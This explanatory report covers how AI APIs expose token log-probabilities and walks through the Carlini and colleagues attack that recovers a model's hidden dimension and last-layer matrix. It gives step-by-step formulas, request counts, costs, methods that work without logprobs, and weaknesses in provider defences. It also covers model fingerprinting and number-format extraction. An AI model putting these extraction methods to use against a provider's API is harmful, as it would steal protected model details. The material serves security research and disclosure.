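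In the older interface, a candidate is a complete response, and a customer can ask for several. Each candidate contains the text and its logprobs, so removing candidates also removed the place where Google reported logprobs. But Google had to move the text elsewhere and could have moved the logprobs too. Customers who want only one answer may still want to know how confident the model was in it. The removal of candidates explains how logprobs disappeared from the newer interface, but not why Google switched them off in the older one, which still has candidates.

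Gemini 2.5 was therefore the last safe choice for customers who depend on logprobs. In April 2026, Google Cloud moved the retirement date of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite on Vertex AI to 16 October 2026. If Google kept to that date, it shut down the last Gemini models known to return logprobs, about 16 months after making the feature generally available.

### Claude has always returned text alone

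According to Hsiao, none of Anthropic's Claude models has ever returned logprobs. Anthropic has not offered logit bias either, so customers can't push Claude towards particular tokens to learn how likely they were.

Customers can estimate a probability only roughly by repeating a request. Suppose Claude would label a complaint "urgent" 90 percent of the time. After 100 requests, the standard error of the estimate is three percentage points, so the customer could not reliably tell 90 percent from 95. A single logprob would give the figure directly.

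Anthropic never offered logprobs, so there is no withdrawal date to compare with other events. The attack on the last layer can't have been its original reason for leaving them out, because Anthropic opened its API in March 2023 and researchers disclosed the attack that December. The attack could have given Anthropic a reason to leave the API unchanged, since it relied on logit bias. Anthropic may have wanted to protect the model more generally, but it may also have wanted to keep the interface simple or believed that few customers would use the feature.

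Claude and the newest Gemini models do not return logprobs, which limits what researchers can compare. Hsiao wanted to test whether logprobs or a model's written statement of confidence gave better scores when models grade texts. Of the three companies' models in the study, only OpenAI's still returned logprobs across several generations, so Hsiao had to limit that comparison to them. Hsiao describes OpenAI's models as the only leading family that still did this, but the study did not include models from xAI, which offered logprobs in 2025.

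### About a quarter of the services on one marketplace

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) surveyed OpenRouter, which offers more than 500 models from over 60 providers through one API. They counted each provider's offering of a model as a separate endpoint, so a popular open-weight model can appear many times.

The researchers sent the single letter "x" to each of the 813 endpoints listed on OpenRouter and asked for one token in return. They received a proper response from 710. Many of the failures came from request limits, especially for free models. When the researchers sent the same request to those 710 endpoints with logprobs switched on, 164 of them, or 23 percent, returned logprobs.

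The share would lie between 20 and 33 percent of all 813 endpoints, depending on how many of the unreachable ones also supported logprobs. It does not measure how much customers used each endpoint, and the method could miss some endpoints that supported logprobs. On 24 September 2025, for example, requests to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter began to fail if they asked for logprobs and fewer than 16 output tokens, although OpenAI's own API still accepted them. A one-token test through OpenRouter after that date would have counted those models as not supporting logprobs.

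Providers also differed in how many logprobs they returned for each token. Fireworks AI, which hosts open-weight models, and Microsoft's Azure returned 5, xAI returned 8, and the others returned 20. The researchers collected GPT-4o's logprobs through Azure, which sells access to OpenAI's models, but OpenAI returned up to 20 for the same model. Azure's lower limit therefore did little to protect GPT-4o, because anyone who wanted more logprobs could buy access from OpenAI.

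In 2025, all the xAI models available on OpenRouter returned logprobs, including Grok 4. xAI kept Grok 4's weights private, as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do with their best models, so it had similar secrets to protect, but it still chose to return the top eight logprobs. xAI may have changed this since.

The survey also found logprobs for models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, both of which publish weights. DeepSeek's own service returned them in August and September 2025. Chauvin and colleagues later collected logprobs from ten providers over several months to detect unannounced changes. The evidence for Mistral is less direct because its own service was not among the ten, though its open-weight models returned logprobs through other companies.

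### Why hosts of open-weight models have less to protect

Of the 189 endpoints in that longer collection, 151 belonged to Fireworks, Lambda, Crusoe, Nebius, Chutes and Hyperbolic, which mainly rent out computers to run open-weight models. These companies have little reason to hide probabilities, because withholding the top 20 logprobs would be a small inconvenience to users and would keep nothing secret. Anyone can download a model's files to find its hidden dimension or last weight matrix. To train a student model on the full output distribution, they can run the teacher on their own hardware and save every logit.

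Returning logprobs is also easy. Chauvin and colleagues produced them for their laboratory tests with vLLM, free software that many hosts use to run models. Google Cloud offers both vLLM and Google's open-weight Gemma models, so a Vertex AI customer can read Gemma's logprobs even though Google no longer provides them for Gemini 3. The same applies to OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models.

A host may still want to hide how it runs a model. It could save money by storing the weights at lower numerical precision, which can change the answers slightly, and logprobs would make this much easier for customers to detect. Some hosts also run private versions that customers have trained on their own data, whose weights are not public.

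Open weights make access to token probabilities possible, but a host must still choose to provide it. Fireworks's limit of five can't be meant to keep a public model's weights secret, so it more likely reflects response size or an API design choice. A customer who needs more can move the same model to another host or run it themselves. Customers of Gemini or Claude can't, because Google and Anthropic control the weights and decide what every authorised seller can return.

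## The attack that recovered the last layer of OpenAI models

The attack that led OpenAI and Google to change their APIs in early 2024 needed only a large number of ordinary requests. An attacker could combine top-k logprobs with logit bias to recover a model's hidden dimension and, for more money, a scrambled copy of its embedding projection matrix. Carlini and colleagues tried this on five OpenAI models with the company's permission. Earlier methods had copied whole neural networks from their outputs, but only small ones. They needed very precise outputs and arbitrary numerical inputs, and a model that reads tokens does not accept such inputs. In a blog post about the work, Carlini and colleagues admit that they too had considered such attacks impractical.

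### Why the logits give away the hidden dimension

A token's logit is a weighted sum of the *h* numbers in the hidden vector, where *h* is the hidden dimension. The weights are the token's row of the embedding projection matrix, *W*. The model can change the logits only by changing those *h* numbers, however many logits there are.

Suppose the model in the four-token example has a hidden dimension of 2, and the rows of *W* are (2, 0) for "blue", (1, 1) for "clear", (0, 3) for "grey" and (−1, 1) for "green". The hidden vector (1, 0) gives the earlier logits 2, 1, 0 and −1. A second prompt with the hidden vector (0, 1) gives 0, 1, 3 and 1. A third with the hidden vector (2, 1) gives 4, 3, 3 and −1, which is twice the first list plus the second. Every other prompt also gives a weighted sum of the first two lists. An attacker who saw only the logits could notice this and conclude that the hidden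 dimension *h* is 2.

For a real model, the attacker sends many random prompts and makes the resulting logits the columns of a matrix *Q*. If the columns of *H* are the hidden vectors for the same prompts, then *Q* = *WH*. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a linear combination of the others. The rank of *Q* can't exceed *h*, because *W* has only *h* columns. It reaches *h* once there are enough prompts, provided that their hidden vectors span all *h* dimensions and no column of *W* is redundant. Logits for any set of slightly more than *h* tokens are normally enough, so the attacker doesn't need the whole vocabulary, and measuring the dimension is much cheaper than recovering the matrix.

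Rounding errors complicate the count because they make every column look slightly independent of the rest. The attack therefore uses the singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into perpendicular directions. Each direction has a singular value, which measures how far the data extend along it. Directions that come from the model have large values, and those from rounding have tiny ones. The attacker sorts the values and looks for the largest ratio between consecutive values.

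Carlini and colleagues first tested this on models whose dimensions were public. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the number of large singular values grew with the number of prompts but stopped at 2,048. The sharpest drop in the size of the singular values came at 2,047, one short of the true dimension. The estimate was within one of the true dimension for five of six models, including the largest, LLaMA 65B, which has a dimension of 8,192.

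The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions but appeared to have 757. When Carlini and colleagues examined its hidden vectors directly, they found only 757 distinct directions at the model's usual numerical precision. The other 11 appeared at higher precision, but the vectors varied very little along them. The attack measures how many dimensions the hidden vectors noticeably use, which can be slightly fewer than the model has.

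The singular values can also reveal how a model normalises its hidden vector before the last layer. LayerNorm, a common method, subtracts the average of the vector's entries, which removes one dimension, and then usually adds a fixed offset that hides the loss. RMSNorm, another method, does not subtract the average. If the attacker subtracts the average response from every list of logits, the offset disappears, and the number of large singular values falls by one for a model with LayerNorm but not for one with RMSNorm. The number fell for OpenAI's ada and babbage, two small GPT-3 models. Carlini and colleagues could not run this test on GPT-3.5 because they had already deleted its logprobs for security reasons.

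### Why the matrix comes out scrambled

The decomposition also yields most of *W*. It writes *Q* as the product *UΣV*<sup>T</sup>, where *Σ* contains the singular values and *U* and *V* contain perpendicular directions. The attacker keeps the *h* large singular values and multiplies both sides by *V*:

$$U\Sigma = QV = W(HV) = WG$$

The attacker can calculate *UΣ* from the logits alone. It equals *WG*, where *G* = *HV* is an *h* × *h* matrix that the attacker doesn't know, because it depends on the hidden vectors. Each column of *UΣ* is therefore a linear combination of the columns of *W* with unknown coefficients.

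More requests would not determine *W* exactly, because different matrices can produce the same logits. In the four-token model, doubling the first number in each row of *W* and halving the first number in every hidden vector leaves all the logits unchanged. More generally, for any invertible matrix *G*, the matrix *WG* and the hidden vector *G*<sup>−1</sup>*g* give the same logits as *W* and *g*. Carlini and colleagues prove that the earlier layers of a transformer, the type of network behind these models, can be altered to make this kind of change to the hidden vectors. Two models with different last matrices can therefore give identical answers to every prompt.

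Normalisation narrows the ambiguity because it forces the hidden vectors onto a sphere, or something close to one, and only rotations and reflections preserve a sphere. In principle, an attacker can therefore recover *W* up to a rotation or reflection, which roughly halves the number of unknown values. Carlini and colleagues found a method for doing this and ran it on Pythia-14M, a tiny model. Its running time can grow with the sixth power of *h*, so doubling the hidden dimension could make it 64 times slower, and they consider it impractical for large production models.

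In LLaMA 7B, *W* has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 131 million numbers, while *G* has about 17 million. The attack therefore leaves roughly one number undetermined for every eight in the matrix. To check the rest, Carlini and colleagues calculated the *G* that best aligned their result with the real matrix and measured the remaining error. The error was between 0.00003 and 0.0006 for the six open models, compared with 0.02 for a random matrix. An attacker couldn't do this alignment because it requires the real weights.

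### Rebuilding the logits through logit bias

No production API returned logits, so the attacker had to reconstruct them from logprobs. OpenAI returned up to five logprobs per position at the time, and each included a normalising term that changed whenever the attacker changed the logit bias.

A reference token removes that term. Let *R* be the most likely token, *i* the token the attacker wants to measure, and *B* the bias added to *i*. If *S* is the sum of all the exponentials after the bias, the API reports

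$$y_R = z_R - \log S$$

$$y_i = z_i + B - \log S$$

Both logprobs contain the same unknown log *S*, so it cancels when the attacker subtracts one from the other:

$$z_R - z_i = y_R - y_i + B$$

The bias must be large enough to bring token *i* into the top-k list, and the attacker must bias few enough tokens at once that *R* stays on the list. With a top-5 list, the attacker can raise four tokens at once and keep *R* in fifth place.

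Suppose the API for the four-token example returns the top three logprobs. The attacker uses "blue" as the reference and adds 5 to the logits of "grey" and "green". The four logits become 2, 1, 5 and 4, their exponentials add up to 213.118, and the logarithm of that sum is 5.362. The API returns −0.362 for "grey", −1.362 for "green" and −3.362 for "blue". The formula gives −3.362 + 0.362 + 5 = 2 for "grey" and −3.362 + 1.362 + 5 = 3 for "green". Both differences are correct, because the original logits were 2 for "blue", 0 for "grey" and −1 for "green". The attacker has learned two unknown logits, relative to that of "blue", from one request.

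A top-5 list reveals four logits per request, so covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 requests for each prompt. The attacker learns the logits only relative to the reference, but can still count the dimensions correctly, because subtracting the average from each list makes the prompts comparable.

In theory, the attacker can learn five logits per request without the reference by treating the five logprobs as five equations. Carlini and colleagues also derived this method, but in practice it needed 0.64 requests per logit. When the bias is large, the method takes the logarithm of the difference between two almost equal numbers. This magnifies rounding errors, so the attacker has to repeat requests with other biases.

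They saved more by making each request cover several prompts. Before OpenAI stopped combining echo with logprobs, one request could return a list of logprobs for every prefix of a long prompt. After that, the API returned lists only for generated tokens, so the attacker had to control what the model generated. Carlini and colleagues gave one token a large bias, so that the model repeated it, and gave four others a slightly smaller bias, so that they stayed on the list but weren't generated. If the repeated token is "x", the first list belongs to the original prompt, the second to the prompt followed by "x", and the third to the prompt followed by "x x".

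Generating more tokens per request lowered the cost of each logit, because OpenAI charged by the token and each request to gpt-3.5-turbo carried about seven tokens of overhead. A request with a one-token prompt and one generated token used nine tokens to reveal four logits, or 2.25 tokens per logit. With 20 generated tokens, it used 28 tokens to reveal 80 logits, or 0.35 per logit.

### With one logprob or none

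Shortening the list would not have stopped the attack. Carlini and colleagues considered an API stricter than any they expected a provider to build. It returns only the logprob of the most likely token, and customers can lower a token's logit by exactly 1 or leave it alone. Lowering an unlikely token still moves a little probability to the top token. If *y* and *y′* are the top token's logprobs before and after the change, the probability of the lowered token is

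$$p = \frac{e^{y-y'} - 1}{1/e - 1}$$

Lowering the logit of "green" by 1 in the example raises the logprob of "blue" from −0.4402 to −0.4197, and the formula gives 0.032, the correct probability. The first request can be reused for every other token, so the method needs about one request per logit. It is less reliable for unlikely tokens, because rounding can easily hide the small change in the top logprob. If a token has a probability of one in a million, that change is less than a millionth.

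Even an API that returns only text can leak logits if it accepts logit bias. At a temperature of zero, the model always writes the token with the highest logit. In the example, the logit for "green" is 3 below the logit for "blue", so adding a bias of 2.9 to "green" leaves the output at "blue", and a bias of 3.1 changes it to "green". The attacker can find the switching point by repeatedly halving the range of possible biases, and ten requests narrow a range of 100 to about 0.1.

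Changing many biases at once makes this more efficient. Suppose the attacker adds 1.5 to "clear", 1.8 to "grey" and 3.2 to "green", and the model writes "clear". The biased logit of "clear" must be the highest, so its original logit was at most 1.5 below "blue", at least 0.3 above "grey" and at least 1.7 above "green". This one word gives the attacker three inequalities, and combining thousands of them narrows the possible range of each logit. In the best version, the attacker chooses biases that make every token about equally likely to be the output, so that each answer is as informative as possible.

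| Method in Carlini and colleagues | Requests per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|
| Top-5 logprobs with a reference token | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Top-5 logprobs without a reference | 0.64 | 11.5 |
| Top logprob only | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| No logprobs, one token at a time | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| No logprobs, many tokens at once | 5.4 | 15.7 |
| No logprobs, balanced biases | 3.7 | 18.0 |

An average of 3.7 requests per logit leaves limited room for improvement. OpenAI allowed biases on 300 tokens per request, so each answer carries at most about 8.2 bits of information. If the logits are spread evenly over a range of 100, no method can reach the same precision with fewer than about three requests per logit. Real logits are not spread evenly, so an attacker who knew their typical distribution might do better.

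The figures for attacks without logprobs come from easier conditions than those of a live service. The published code for these methods, listed in Ecosyste.ms' *Supplementary code for Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), works on known lists of logits and makes no API calls. On a live service, small variations between identical requests could mislead an attacker near a switching point. Repeating the doubtful requests would help but would cost more.

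### What the attack recovered

Carlini and colleagues used the reference-token method to recover the hidden dimensions of five models that OpenAI offered on 1 January 2024. OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
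| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

To find babbage's dimension, an attacker needs slightly more than 2,048 logits for each of slightly more than 2,048 prompts, or about 4.2 million logits. At four logits per request, that takes roughly one million requests, or fewer if each request covers several positions. Carlini and colleagues report an upper limit of four million requests, which leaves room for extra prompts and repeated requests. To recover the whole matrix, the attacker needs logits for the full vocabulary on each prompt. GPT-3's vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens, so the total for babbage rises to around 26 million requests, within the reported limit of 40 million.

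After alignment, the extracted matrices for ada and babbage differed from the real ones by 0.0005 and 0.0007, about the same as the worst results on open models. One passage in the paper states that the attack on the entire layer worked for all five models, but the results table lists that attack as not implemented for babbage-002 and the two GPT-3.5 models, to protect their weights. For those three, the paper demonstrates only the recovery of the hidden dimension.

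The estimate of under $2,000 for the GPT-3.5 matrix in the paper's abstract is also the lower of two prices. It applies to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, while the chat model would have cost four times as much, probably in part because chat requests include overhead tokens.

OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish the dimensions of the GPT-3.5 models. Carlini and colleagues considered it harmless to publish those of the other three models because they were deprecated. Ada and babbage were indeed deprecated and days from closing, but OpenAI did not announce the closure of babbage-002 until 2025. The hidden dimension is sensitive because it tends to rise with the total number of parameters, which a competitor could use to estimate what a model costs to run. In *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user compared GPT-3.5 Turbo with the largest GPT-3 model,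 which had 12,288 dimensions and 175 billion parameters, and suspected that OpenAI had stopped boasting about size once its production models became smaller.

### The disclosure and the changes of March 2024

Carlini and colleagues had the idea in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on the APIs of production models. They built a proof of concept in November, and in December they notified the vulnerable providers and several others that might be vulnerable to variants of the attack. After the customary 90 days, Google changed its API, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. The researchers published the paper later that month. Finlayson and colleagues found the same weakness independently.

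At the time, both companies were making the vulnerable combination of logprobs and logit bias more widely available. OpenAI added logprobs to its chat models in December 2023, which let the researchers use their cheapest method on gpt-3.5-turbo-1106. Google added support for both features to its Vertex AI software library on 11 December, according to *pypi google-cloud-aiplatform 1.38.0* (2023). The timing suggests that neither company had seen the combination as a security problem.

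OpenAI continued to accept requests that combined logprobs and logit bias, although Carlini and colleagues describe both companies as limiting them. According to the paper's appendix, OpenAI "removed the ability for logit bias to impact the top logprobs". A developer reached the same conclusion in *Logit_bias does not work now*, reporting that since 3 March the bias had still influenced which token the model wrote, but not the returned logprobs.

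In the four-token example, adding 5 to "grey" and "green" still makes the model write one of them about 95 times in 100. But the API now reports −0.440 for "blue", −1.440 for "clear" and −2.440 for "grey", as if there were no bias. The reference-token formula no longer works, because "green" never appears on the list and the numbers for the other tokens don't change. In another thread, *Logit_bias not working as expected*, a developer had used bias to force a multiple-choice answer. The model answered "B", although the logprobs were still higher for openings such as "The" and "Option".

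OpenAI increased the number of alternatives at about the same time. A user in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* reported that since 4 March, biased tokens had remained in the list and that it was possible to request 20 logprobs instead of five. Once bias can't add new tokens to the list, a longer list shows only the 20 most likely tokens for that prompt. The attack needs logits for the same few thousand tokens across a few thousand prompts, so 20 at a time from a list that the attacker can't control are too few for the direct method. This may be why OpenAI felt able to show ordinary customers more, though it did not give this as a reason.

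Some harmless uses stopped working. The developer in *Logit_bias does not work now* had set the bias of certain tokens to 100 so that the list would contain only those tokens, much as the theory-of-mind study did with its candidate answers. Now the developer could compare candidates only if they were all already among the most likely tokens. The 20 most likely tokens would often include labels such as A, B and C, but a rare word would still be missing.

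This is one of the few restrictions whose cause is well documented. Carlini and colleagues state that OpenAI and Google modified their APIs in response to the attack, and one of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI. Customers still had to work out the cause themselves. In *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, one user blamed a different paper, about extracting training data, and another objected that it had come out more than three months before the change. The first user then posted the right link.

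Google's change is less well documented. Llumiverse, a software package for connecting to language models, contains a copy of the request format for Google's PaLM 2 text model that includes logprobs, logit bias and echo, so PaLM 2 customers seem to have had the combination that the attack requires. But Google Cloud's release notes for its generative AI services from May 2023 to March 2024 mention neither logprobs nor logit bias and announce no restriction. It is unclear whether Google rejected requests that used both or, like OpenAI, stopped the bias from affecting the logprobs. The claim that Google acted at all relies on the researchers' account. Nine of the fourteen authors worked at Google DeepMind, so they were well placed to know but not independent.

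When Google later introduced logprobs for Gemini, it appears to have left out logit bias. After the release of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a developer, O_P, asked for it in *We need a logit_bias parameter*, mainly to force yes-or-no answers and ban overused words. Google replied that it understood the importance of the request. Leaving out logit bias blocks this attack while still allowing logprobs, but Google has not cited the attack as its reason.

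### How well the defences work

Removing logit bias is the surest defence for a provider that wants to keep offering logprobs. Carlini and colleagues note that Anthropic and others that had never offered logit bias were not vulnerable. But removing it would hurt customers who use it to restrict a model to certain words or steer its style. OpenAI's help page, *Using logit bias to alter token probability with the OpenAI API*, still described the parameter in July 2026, so the company presumably judged the harm to customers too great or the remaining risk too low.

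Carlini and colleagues also propose replacing logit bias with a block-list, which would let customers ban tokens but not promote them. They say this would prevent the attack, but it would do so only if the API reports the logprobs from before the ban. If the API calculates them after removing the banned tokens, a variant of their top-logprob method still works. Banning "green" in the example raises the logprob of "blue" from −0.4402 to −0.4076. The ratio of the old probability to the new one is 0.968, so "green" must have had a probability of 3.2 percent before the ban.

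The same condition explains why OpenAI's solution works. A provider that separates bias from logprobs must also withhold the logprob of any output token outside the top 20. Otherwise, an attacker could use a large bias to force any token into the output and read its unbiased logprob.

Forbidding customers to use bias and logprobs in the same request would close that gap without removing either option, but it would still allow attacks that need only text. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the attack is ten times cheaper with both options, and their table implies a factor of about 15 between the best methods. Finding the dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would therefore cost roughly $2,000 to $3,000 instead of $200, which might deter a student but hardly a competing AI company. Time could be a greater obstacle. At 100 requests a second, the reported upper limit of 40 million requests takes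 less than five days, but ten times as many would take 46 days, giving the provider weeks to notice.

Catching the attacker in that time is not easy. A provider could limit the number of biased requests per prompt, but the limit would have to be about 410 to prevent anyone from measuring a dimension of 2,048 with top-5 lists. The limit would itself be a clue to the model's size unless the provider chose it independently of that size. The provider would also have to track prompts across all its customers, since an attacker could spread the requests over many accounts, and this tracking creates privacy risks. Carlini and colleagues also doubt that automatic detection of suspicious patterns would work, because researchers have often defeated similar systems.

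Adding noise to the logits makes the extracted matrix less accurate, but it also makes the model's outputs less useful. The noise has to stay the same whenever a customer repeats a prompt, or an attacker could average it away. The small errors that providers already introduce by storing weights at lower precision are not enough to stop the attack. When Carlini and colleagues reduced LLaMA 7B from 16 bits per weight to 8 and then 4, they recovered the same hidden dimension with the same number of requests.

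Providers could also change the model. The attack works because the last step from a small vector to a large one is purely linear, meaning that it only adds and scales its inputs. A provider could insert a wider layer followed by a nonlinear function, but that layer would have to be wider than the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this would add more than ten billion weights, which is more than LLaMA 7B has in total.

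A much cheaper defense misleads the attacker about the dimension. After training, the provider adds extra columns to *W* and feeds them random numbers, small enough to leave the predictions almost unchanged but large enough to look like real dimensions. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768. This hides the model's size, which is a trade secret, but protects the weights less, because the original columns are still mixed into what the attacker extracts.

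### Beyond the last layer

The attack recovers only a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B, *W* accounts for about 2 percent of the weights, and the last layer alone is not enough to run a language model. Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer. They leave open whether attacks like theirs threaten a company more than distillation does, which copies a model's behaviour without recovering its weights.

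Carlini and colleagues also see no obvious way to reach the layer before the last one. The method depends on every output being a weighted sum of the same hidden numbers, and earlier layers contain nonlinear functions that break this pattern. In the blog post, their answer to whether the attack could extend to the entire model is "Probably not", or at least not directly. An attack based on a different principle might succeed.

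Learning more about the layer already recovered may be easier. Providers often store weights with only 4 or 8 bits each, so each weight can take only a few values. Infinitely many matrices *WG* fit the logits, but probably only one consists entirely of permitted values. Finding it would remove the scrambling and give a nearly exact copy of *W*. This kind of search is extremely hard in general, and some encryption systems rely on similar problems, but particular cases can be easier.

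An attacker might also study a company's fine-tuning service, which adapts a model to a customer's data, by extracting the last layer before and after fine-tuning to see whether it changed. Carlini and colleagues suggest this but did not try it. They also warn that other request options, such as temperature and limits on how many tokens the model may choose from, could leak logits if providers let customers set them freely.

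Later work has concentrated on the version of the attack that OpenAI's change left open, which uses only logit bias and no logprobs. Mitka (2024) studies this version in a bachelor's thesis at the University of Twente that has the same title as the original paper. Mitka claims a new algorithm that recovers the complete set of logits more efficiently than previous ones, and supports the claim with a theoretical analysis and numerical experiments. OpenAI's March 2024 change protected its models largely by making the attack more expensive, so a faster method would weaken that protection.

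## What else output probabilities reveal: model identity, number format and hidden prompts

Logprobs can expose more than a model's last layer. Researchers have used them to identify which model produced an answer, find out how precisely a provider's software stores logits, and reconstruct prompts that a company had hidden from users. The number-format test needs only 20 logprobs. Most of the other methods need thousands, which a customer can collect only by combining many requests.

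### How a model's outputs identify it

Finlayson and colleagues independently found the weakness behind the last-layer attack and focused on what customers could do with it. A model's logits are always weighted sums of the columns of its last matrix, so the model can produce only a small part of all conceivable outputs. They call this part the model's image. Models with different last layers almost always have different images, so the image works as a signature.

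In the four-token example with a hidden dimension of 2, every output satisfies one equation, where ℓ is a token's logprob:

$$4\ell_{\text{blue}} - 7\ell_{\text{clear}} + 2\ell_{\text{grey}} + \ell_{\text{green}} = 0$$

The logprobs −0.440, −1.440, −2.440 and −3.440 satisfy the equation exactly. If another model gives the four tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, the left side comes to −2.58, so the example model can't have produced that output. Every output of a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096 must satisfy about 96,000 such equations, and an output from a different model has practically no chance of satisfying them all.

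Finlayson and colleagues tested the idea on saved versions of Pythia-70M, a small open model. An output from the version saved at training step 120,000 fitted that version's image, but not the images of the versions before and after it or of similar models. The check doesn't require knowing the prompt.

Collecting the image of a commercial model in early 2024 required the same combination of logit bias and top-k logprobs as the last-layer attack. It was harder with OpenAI's API because identical requests could return any of several slightly different outputs. Finlayson and colleagues left the two most likely tokens unbiased in each request. Biasing other tokens doesn't change the difference between these two tokens' logprobs, so they used it to identify which version had produced the output. This left room for only three new tokens in a top-5 list. They estimated that, with four versions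 in circulation, collecting the image of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost $2,724, compared with $512 if the API always returned the same output. Finding only the hidden dimension is cheaper because it requires logprobs for fewer tokens, and the paper's abstract gives a cost of under $1,000 for learning non-public details of gpt-3.5-turbo.

Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and 4,650th, but they guessed that the real dimension was 4,096, because designers often choose powers of two and faulty outputs would raise the apparent dimension. About 500 faulty outputs, or roughly one in twelve, would explain the gap. The guess is plausible but unconfirmed. OpenAI confirmed to Carlini and colleagues that another model, babbage-002, has a dimension of 1,536, which is not a power of two. Finlayson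 and colleagues also inferred that gpt-3.5-turbo probably used about 7 billion parameters for each token, like most known models with a dimension of 4,096. That estimate depends on the first guess, and the total number of parameters could be much larger if the model used only part of its network for each token.

A customer who saved a model's image could compare it with a later one to detect an unannounced update. The kind of difference also gives a clue to what the provider did:

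| What has changed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Neither the logits nor the image | no update |
| The logits for the same prompt, but not the image | a new hidden prompt, or training that left the last layer alone |
| The image, in a limited number of directions | an update with LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning |
| The whole image | full fine-tuning |

The same comparison could expose a company that breaches an open model's licence by selling the model as its own, even if the company added a hidden prompt to disguise the model. But the company could escape detection by fine-tuning the model slightly.

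An image also lets a customer collect later outputs with fewer requests. In the example, the customer can use the equation to calculate the logprob of "green" from the other three. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, this cuts the number of requests for a full output from at least 20,000 to about 800. Customers could also share one image.

OpenAI's March 2024 change ended the cheap method, because logit bias no longer affects the logprobs the API returns. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that a method using only logit bias and text would take 800,000 requests per output and cost $16,384 to obtain the model's image. Customers who only want to detect a change can use the logprobs of a single output token, as Chauvin and colleagues did, but they learn less about the cause.

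### A signature that is harder to forge

Anyone who has collected a model's image can make up logprobs that fit it, so the signature is weak evidence in a dispute, where one side may have a motive to fake an output. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) relies on a second restriction that is much harder to imitate.

Nearly all current models normalise the hidden vector just before the last layer. This fixes the vector's length, so it lies on a sphere. The last layer then stretches and rotates the sphere, so the logits lie on an ellipsoid in thousands of dimensions.

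If the example model normalises its hidden vectors to a length of 1, it can still produce the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), but not (2, 1), which would give the logits 4, 3, 3 and −1. Those logits satisfy the equation above, so they would pass the older test. Someone who knows the last layer can recover the vector (2, 1) from them, find that its length is about 2.24 instead of 1, and reject them.

Finlayson and colleagues tried this on outputs from four open models: Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and gpt-oss. They adjusted each model's outputs to fit the images of the others, as a forger would. Each model's own outputs still lay closest to its ellipse, by several orders of magnitude. The test even distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the previous saved version.

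Every known method of forging an output requires the attacker to find the ellipse first. Its equation has *h*(*h* + 3)/2 unknown coefficients, where *h* is the hidden dimension, and the attacker needs about that many full outputs to determine them. For a dimension of 4,096, that means 8.4 million outputs, while finding the image takes only about 4,096. Finlayson and colleagues put the cost for gpt-3.5-turbo at $150,699 at September 2025 prices, using the upper estimate of 4,650 for its dimension. If the true figure is 4,096, the cost falls to roughly $103,000, because it grows with about the cube of the dimension. A rival company could afford either sum.

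The calculation is a bigger obstacle, because the time needed to fit the ellipse grows with the sixth power of the dimension. Finlayson and colleagues recovered the ellipse of a tiny model with 64 dimensions and timed their software on problems with up to 256. Extrapolating from those times, they estimated that fitting the ellipse of a typical model with 70 billion parameters would take thousands of years on the same 64 processors, though they warn that this is only a rough guide. They call the signature forgery-resistant rather than unforgeable because they have no proof that a forger must find the whole ellipse.

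They propose using the ellipse like a secret key. A provider would give it to a trusted third party but keep the prompts and the rest of the model private. If a customer sued over a harmful answer and the provider denied producing it, the third party could check the customer's saved logprobs. The third party would have to be very trustworthy, since anyone who holds the ellipse can forge outputs. A customer could also cheat by joining genuine lists of logprobs from different answers into a sentence the model never wrote. The provider could expose this by keeping a record of every output, which would be expensive. Alternatively, the third party could use a prompt-reconstruction model to test whether each list fits the text before it.

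No major commercial API returns the full logprobs that this protocol requires. Google returned some logprobs on Vertex AI in 2025, and Chauvin and colleagues got them from xAI, although Finlayson and colleagues wrote that year that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still giving access to them, and only for a handful of models. These APIs list at most 20 tokens, which is too few to show whether an output lies on the ellipse. Customers can recover the missing logprobs only where the API accepts logit bias.

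### Reading the number format from 20 logprobs

Computers store numbers with a limited number of bits. Near 1, the 32-bit format common in scientific software represents numbers in steps of about 0.00000012, while BF16, a 16-bit format widely used for language models, uses steps of about 0.0078. A shorter format saves memory and time but makes calculations less precise. Companies rarely disclose which formats they use.

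Zhang, Rando and colleagues showed how to infer the number format of a model's logits from the top 20 logprobs at one position, without using logit bias. They presented the method in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026.

APIs usually return logprobs as 32-bit numbers, whatever format the logits had. The software computes them by subtracting the same 32-bit constant from every logit, so they no longer look like BF16 numbers even if the logits were in BF16. If the attacker can find the constant and add it back, the BF16 pattern reappears.

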